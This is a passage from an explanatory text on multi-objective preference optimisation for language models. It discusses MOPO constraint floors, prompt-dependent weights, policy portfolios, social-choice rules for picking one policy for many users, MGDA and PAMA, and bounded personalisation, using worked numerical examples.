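MOPO works with preference probabilities instead of reward scores, so a floor on an objective is easier to interpret than a preference weight. For example, a harmlessness floor of 0.5 means that an annotator judging only harmlessness would choose the policy's response over one from the training data at least half the time.

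To enforce the floors, MOPO gives each constrained objective a multiplier, which sets how much that objective counts relative to the primary one. The multiplier rises while the policy is below the floor and falls when it is above. Training therefore still uses a weighted sum, with weights that the algorithm finds.

In the four-policy example, suppose harmlessness must average at least 0.5 and the developer may randomize between policies. The most helpful solution uses P2 for 80 percent of responses and P3 for 20 percent, for a helpfulness of 0.716. Between P2 and P3, each point of harmlessness gained lowers helpfulness by 1.08 points, so the multiplier is 1.08, which corresponds to preference weights of about (0.48, 0.52). Any floor between 0.45 and 0.70 gives the same weights, and all mixtures of P2 and P3 tie under them, as in the earlier example with a floor.

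In practice, MOPO's floors are weaker than floors chosen in advance. According to the MOPO paper, suitable thresholds are unknown, so the algorithm regularly resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. It also replaces the reference model with that earlier version, which lets the policy move further from the original model than the KL penalty suggests. However, MOPO makes the constraint stricter by applying each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance, because estimates from a limited dataset can be too optimistic.

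In a test with three objectives on a 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humor and 0.17 on harmlessness. PARM, which uses a reward model conditioned on preference weights, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so neither dominates the other. A minimum harmlessness score applies to the average over prompts, so a policy can meet it and still give some very harmful answers.

### Preference weights that vary by prompt

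A person who wants blunt answers about programming may want careful ones about medication. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict the preference weights from the prompt. They argue that users struggle to set the weights by hand, for instance when asking for advice on a sensitive political topic.

The training targets come from existing preference data. For each prompt, the developer scores the response that annotators preferred with every reward model and converts the scores into weights with

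wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest score. If the preferred response scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, then at τ = 1 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The developer can use the predicted weights in MORLHF, or as a default for a preference-conditioned policy when the user gives none.

The formula rests on the doubtful assumption that annotators cared most about whatever the preferred response scored highest on. Almost any answer to a question about yogurt is harmless, so the preferred and rejected responses will both score high on harmlessness. The formula would still put most of the weight on harmlessness, even though it doesn't explain the annotator's preference. The difference between the two responses' scores would be a more relevant signal.

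Liu and colleagues prove that their prompt-dependent weights do better than fixed ones. A prompt-dependent rule can assign the same weights to every prompt, so the best such rule is never worse than the best fixed weights by the criterion used to choose it. But if a user has the same exchange rate between rewards on every prompt, varying the weights can only lower the user's weighted total. That total is a sum over prompts, and using the user's own weights on each prompt maximizes every term.

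### A small portfolio

Someone who doesn't know their preference weights can still choose from a handful of finished policies. With the four invented policies and users whose weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best single policy is P2, with an average weighted sum of 0.61. Offering all four raises the average to 0.73 if everyone picks correctly. Offering only P1 and P4 achieves about 94 percent of that gain, with an average of 0.725.

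Mukherjee and colleagues train such a portfolio directly. Their method, HaM, trains several policies together, five by default, to maximize the portfolio's hypervolume, measured from zero. This encourages the policies to differ, because two similar policies would add little more hypervolume than one. The five policies share one network except for the last layer, so storing them takes about as much space as storing one. Computing the hypervolume takes twice as much work with each extra policy, because the formula sums over every nonempty subset of policies, but five policies have only 31 such subsets.

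HaM learns from a fixed dataset. It scores a policy on an objective by averaging the log-probabilities the policy gives to the dataset's responses, weighting each response by its reward, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and report that it produced better fronts than Rewards-in-Context.

The set of policies with the largest hypervolume may not serve users best. Among the four invented policies, P2 and P3 are the best pair when hypervolume is measured from (0, 0), covering an area of 0.47, against 0.32 for P1 and P4. Yet users with evenly spread weights average only 0.67 with P2 and P3. As in the earlier comparison of reference points, measuring from zero favors policies near the middle of the front. Policies at the ends are better for people who want one quality far more than the other.

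### One policy for many people

Suppose a developer can ship only one of the four policies to five people. Three of the people put a preference weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, one puts 0.6 and one puts 0.1.

| Policy | Each of the three at 0.9 | Person at 0.6 | Person at 0.1 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.830 | 0.620 | 0.270 | **3.38** | 0.096 | 0.27 |
| P2 | 0.738 | 0.642 | 0.482 | 3.34 | **0.124** | 0.48 |
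| P3 | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.680 | 2.82 | 0.055 | **0.52** |
| P4 | 0.270 | 0.480 | 0.830 | 2.12 | 0.008 | 0.27 |

Three common rules lead to three different policies. Maximizing the sum of the scores gives P1, maximizing their product gives P2, and maximizing the worst-off person's score gives P3.

Each rule assumes that some comparison between people makes sense. The sum treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whoever receives it. If the fifth person's scores counted 25 percent more than everyone else's, P2 would have the largest sum. Requiring each person's preference weights to add up to 1 settles how much each person counts, but this is a convention and doesn't measure who cares more.

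The product needs no such agreement, because multiplying one person's scores by a constant multiplies every policy's product by the same constant. It does need a meaningful zero, because adding 3 to both rewards leaves everyone's preferences unchanged but makes P1 the policy with the largest product. One reasonable zero is the reward each person would get from the reference model.

Choosing the policy that is best for the worst-off person requires comparing scores across people. Adding 0.05 to all of the fifth person's scores doesn't change what that person wants, but it changes this rule's choice from P3 to P2. Benefits to everyone else also don't affect the choice, however many people they reach. If the developer can choose between policies at random, answering with P2 38 percent of the time and with P3 otherwise gives each of the five people an expected score of 0.60.

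The sum rule adds up the five weighted sums, which gives five times the weighted sum under the average preference weights, here (0.68, 0.32). A developer who averages users' weights and runs MORLHF once is therefore applying the sum rule, perhaps unintentionally.

It also rewards exaggeration. The fourth person prefers P2 and can make the sum rule pick it by claiming a weight of 0 instead of 0.6, which lowers the average from 0.68 to 0.56. A developer who collects weights for this purpose should expect some people to exaggerate their preferences.

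### Majority voting

Voting uses only each person's ranking of the policies, so it doesn't require comparing scores between people. In the example, P1 beats every other policy by at least three votes to two.

With two rewards, such a winner always exists when an odd number of voters each have a strict ranking based on a weighted sum. The policies, in order from most harmless to most helpful, are P4, P3, P2 and P1. The fourth person's scores in this order are 0.48, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.62, which rise to a peak and then fall. Preferences with this shape are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if all voters have single-peaked preferences over the same order, the median voter's favorite beats every alternative in a direct vote. It wins because everyone whose peak is at the favorite, or on the side of it away from the alternative, prefers the favorite, and these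 voters are always a majority.

A dent in the front can give a weighted sum two peaks, but the median voter result still holds. For any two policies on a two-reward front, there is one weight at which a voter is indifferent between them. Everyone on the same side of that weight votes the same way, so the median voter is always in the majority. Black's version also covers people who don't think in weighted sums, such as someone who wants the most helpful policy above a harmlessness floor. Their preferences are single-peaked because their satisfaction rises with helpfulness along the front until a policy falls below the floor.

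The median voter's favorite is hard to manipulate. The fourth person, who gained by lying under the sum rule, cannot move the median of 0.9 by claiming a lower weight. But voting ignores how much people lose. The fifth person gets 0.27 from P1, and voting would still choose P1 if their loss were ten times as large.

With three rewards, a majority vote may not produce a winner. Suppose three policies score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three people weight the rewards (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The first policy beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Whichever policy the developer ships, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

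A compromise policy scoring (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) breaks this cycle because it beats each of the three specialists. But a policy scoring (0.55, 0.20, 0.45) would beat the compromise. If training can also produce policies with the same scores in rotated order, (0.45, 0.55, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.45, 0.55), those three form a new cycle, and the outcome of a series of votes depends on the order in which the developer holds them.

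### Training methods that choose implicitly

Some training methods take no preference weights and return a single policy. The choice of policy still happens, but inside the optimizer, where it is harder to see.

The basic version is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). At each training step, it uses the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, as multi-objective control does for its two goals. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) explains that this is equivalent to finding the step of limited length that makes the smallest improvement on any objective as large as possible. MGDA therefore applies a max-min rule to improvements, whereas the earlier rule for the worst-off person compares final scores. Training stops when no small step improves every objective.

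The units of the rewards affect this choice. Suppose two rewards have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). MGDA gives them equal weight. If the second reward is multiplied by 3, its gradient becomes (0, 3), and the shortest weighted average of the gradients gives the first reward a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Enlarging a reward makes it count more in a fixed weighted sum, but less in MGDA, because a shorter step in its direction now produces the same improvement.

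The choice also depends on the starting model. If every training step improves every reward, training can end only at a policy that dominates the starting model. From a starting model that scores (0.45, 0.40), such a method could reach P2 or P3 but never P1, which both the sum rule and the majority choose.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues use DPO losses and divide each objective's gradient by its current loss before computing the weights, which gives more influence to objectives that seem further from their optimum. They present this as fairer, because a fixed weighting can neglect objectives that are hard to optimize. On a toy problem, their method reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights. However, the problem's two objectives share an optimum, so it tests speed and involves no trade-off.

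The language-model test used a 2.6-billion-parameter model and four criteria from the UltraFeedback dataset: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each method's answers with the best responses in the dataset. The method raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, and no other method made a statistically significant gain. Its lead over equal weights on the individual criteria was between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Criteria such as honesty and truthfulness probably conflict very little, so the experiment gives little evidence of what the method would choose when criteria do conflict.

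*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses PAMA to avoid computing separate gradients. PAMA replaces them with *advantages*, estimates of how much better a response is than expected on each reward. It sets negative advantages to zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero. When every advantage is a single non-negative number, that average is the smallest advantage. If the rewards are humor and length, and a response is much funnier than expected but no longer than expected, the combined signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the response.

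PAMA provably converges to a Pareto-stationary policy. Pareto-stationarity is necessary for Pareto-optimality, but a stationary policy can still be worse than another policy on every reward. The proof applies to the objectives after PAMA has removed the negative advantages, so it doesn't directly cover the original rewards.

In the PAMA experiments, PAMA beat MORLHF on both rewards in three tests, with models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Each test rewarded length and one other quality. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, that quality was humor, and MORLHF lengthened the answers but hardly made them funnier. Different weights or reward scales might have narrowed the gap. PAMA produces a single point, and even if it is excellent, the developer has no setting to move it toward what a particular user wants. RACO corrects conflicting gradients but caps each objective's influence at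 its preference weight, so the developer still controls the choice.

### Personal choice within common limits

If a developer can serve a different policy to each person, people don't have to agree on a rule for choosing one. In the five-person example, letting everyone choose raises the total score from 3.38 to 3.96. Almost all of the gain goes to the fifth person, whose score rises from 0.27 to 0.83. The three people with a weight of 0.9 already had their favorite, and the fourth person gains only 0.02. Personal choice most helps the people whom a common policy serves worst, which supports Rame and colleagues' argument about under-represented groups.

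The totals count only what users get, though. Harmlessness often protects other people, such as the target of a scam the model might help write. A user who puts almost no weight on harmlessness may suffer none of the resulting harm, so the usual case for letting people choose for themselves is weaker here than for humor or length.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose a compromise in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National or international rules set the outer limits, organizations that provide the models may add their own, and users adjust the model within those limits. They also list risks that remain even when no single answer is dangerous. A model that always adapts to its user may reinforce existing opinions, contribute to polarization, or encourage overreliance. It also has to collect personal information. The comparison methods above share this privacy risk, because a record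 of which answers someone preferred on political or medical questions can reveal a lot about them.

In the example, requiring an average harmlessness of at least 0.4 removes P1. The three people who wanted it move to P2, and their scores fall from 0.83 to 0.74. The total is then 3.69, still well above the best common policy's 3.38, so a moderate limit can preserve about half of the gain from personal choice. Under a strict limit of 0.6, the first four people all have to use P3, and the total falls to 2.97, below the total when everyone uses P1.

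The limits work best on rewards that affect other people or involve facts, while style can be left to the user. A developer could let users adjust humor, length and formality, and hold harmlessness and accuracy fixed or above a minimum. The minimum has to hold at every setting a user can reach, and checking only the average reward can miss rare, severe failures.

Someone still has to set the limit, and that is again one decision for many people. The three users who lose P1 would vote against a floor of 0.4, and the other two have nothing at stake. A harmful answer may also hurt people who are not users, and a vote among users would leave them out.
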